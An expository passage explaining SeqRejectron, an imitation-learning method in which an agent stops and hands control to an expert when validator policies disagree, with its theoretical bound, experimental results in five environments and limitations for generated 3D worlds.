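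SeqRejectron starts with all the policies that agree with every recorded action. One of them controls the agent, and a few others act as "validators". The agent stops as soon as a validator would choose a different action. Unfamiliar wallpaper doesn't matter as long as all the policies still choose the same action. The method uses recordings from the test world to help pick validators that will detect a problem in time. If the experts vary their actions, as people do, the agent instead adds up small disagreements and stops when the total passes a threshold.

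The guarantee for experts who don't vary is simple to state. Suppose there are $n$ recordings from each world and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, including the expert's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the stopping rate in the training world and the extra cost in the test world, as a share of the largest possible cost, are both at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\ln|\Pi|}{n}},\qquad k=\lceil\log_2(5/\delta)\rceil.$$

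The bound doesn't depend on episode length, and it holds however the test world differs from the training world. But with a million candidate policies and 99% confidence, reducing both figures to 10% takes about 2.7 million recordings from each world. The method may need far fewer in practice, since bounds like this are usually pessimistic.

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version with 30 demonstrations in five simple environments, none of them a generated 3D world. When the agent stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how often the agent stopped in the training version of each environment, and the share of the gap between the cloned policy and the expert that these handovers closed in the changed version.

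| Environment | Change | Stopped in training version (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4 | 99.8 |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2 | 98 |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4 | 89 |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5 | 61 |
| Walking robot | Motors at 40% strength | 1.6 | 51 |

Carefully choosing the validators clearly beat picking them at random only in the pendulum task. Their ability to disagree mattered more. For the walking robot, validators trained on resampled copies of the same demonstrations closed only 16% of the gap, because they tended to make the same choices as the policy they were checking. The method also helped little when the agent's mistakes led to familiar-looking states. It closed none of the gap after a single shove at the start.

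This approach has serious drawbacks for an agent in generated worlds. The theory guarantees that the agent will seldom stop in new worlds from the training generator, because the expert's states have the same distribution there as in the training worlds. If a tester moves the agent to much larger rooms, the theory gives no useful limit on how often it stops, and it might stop in nearly every episode. The developers would also need to record an expert in those rooms beforehand. In a simulator, anyone who can record the expert's states can usually record the actions too, and could add both to the training data.

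Stopping also has to be safe, and someone has to be available to take over. Goel and colleagues assume that the expert can take over at any moment and at no cost. In the Playroom, that would mean a person watching every episode, ready to take the controls when the agent stops.
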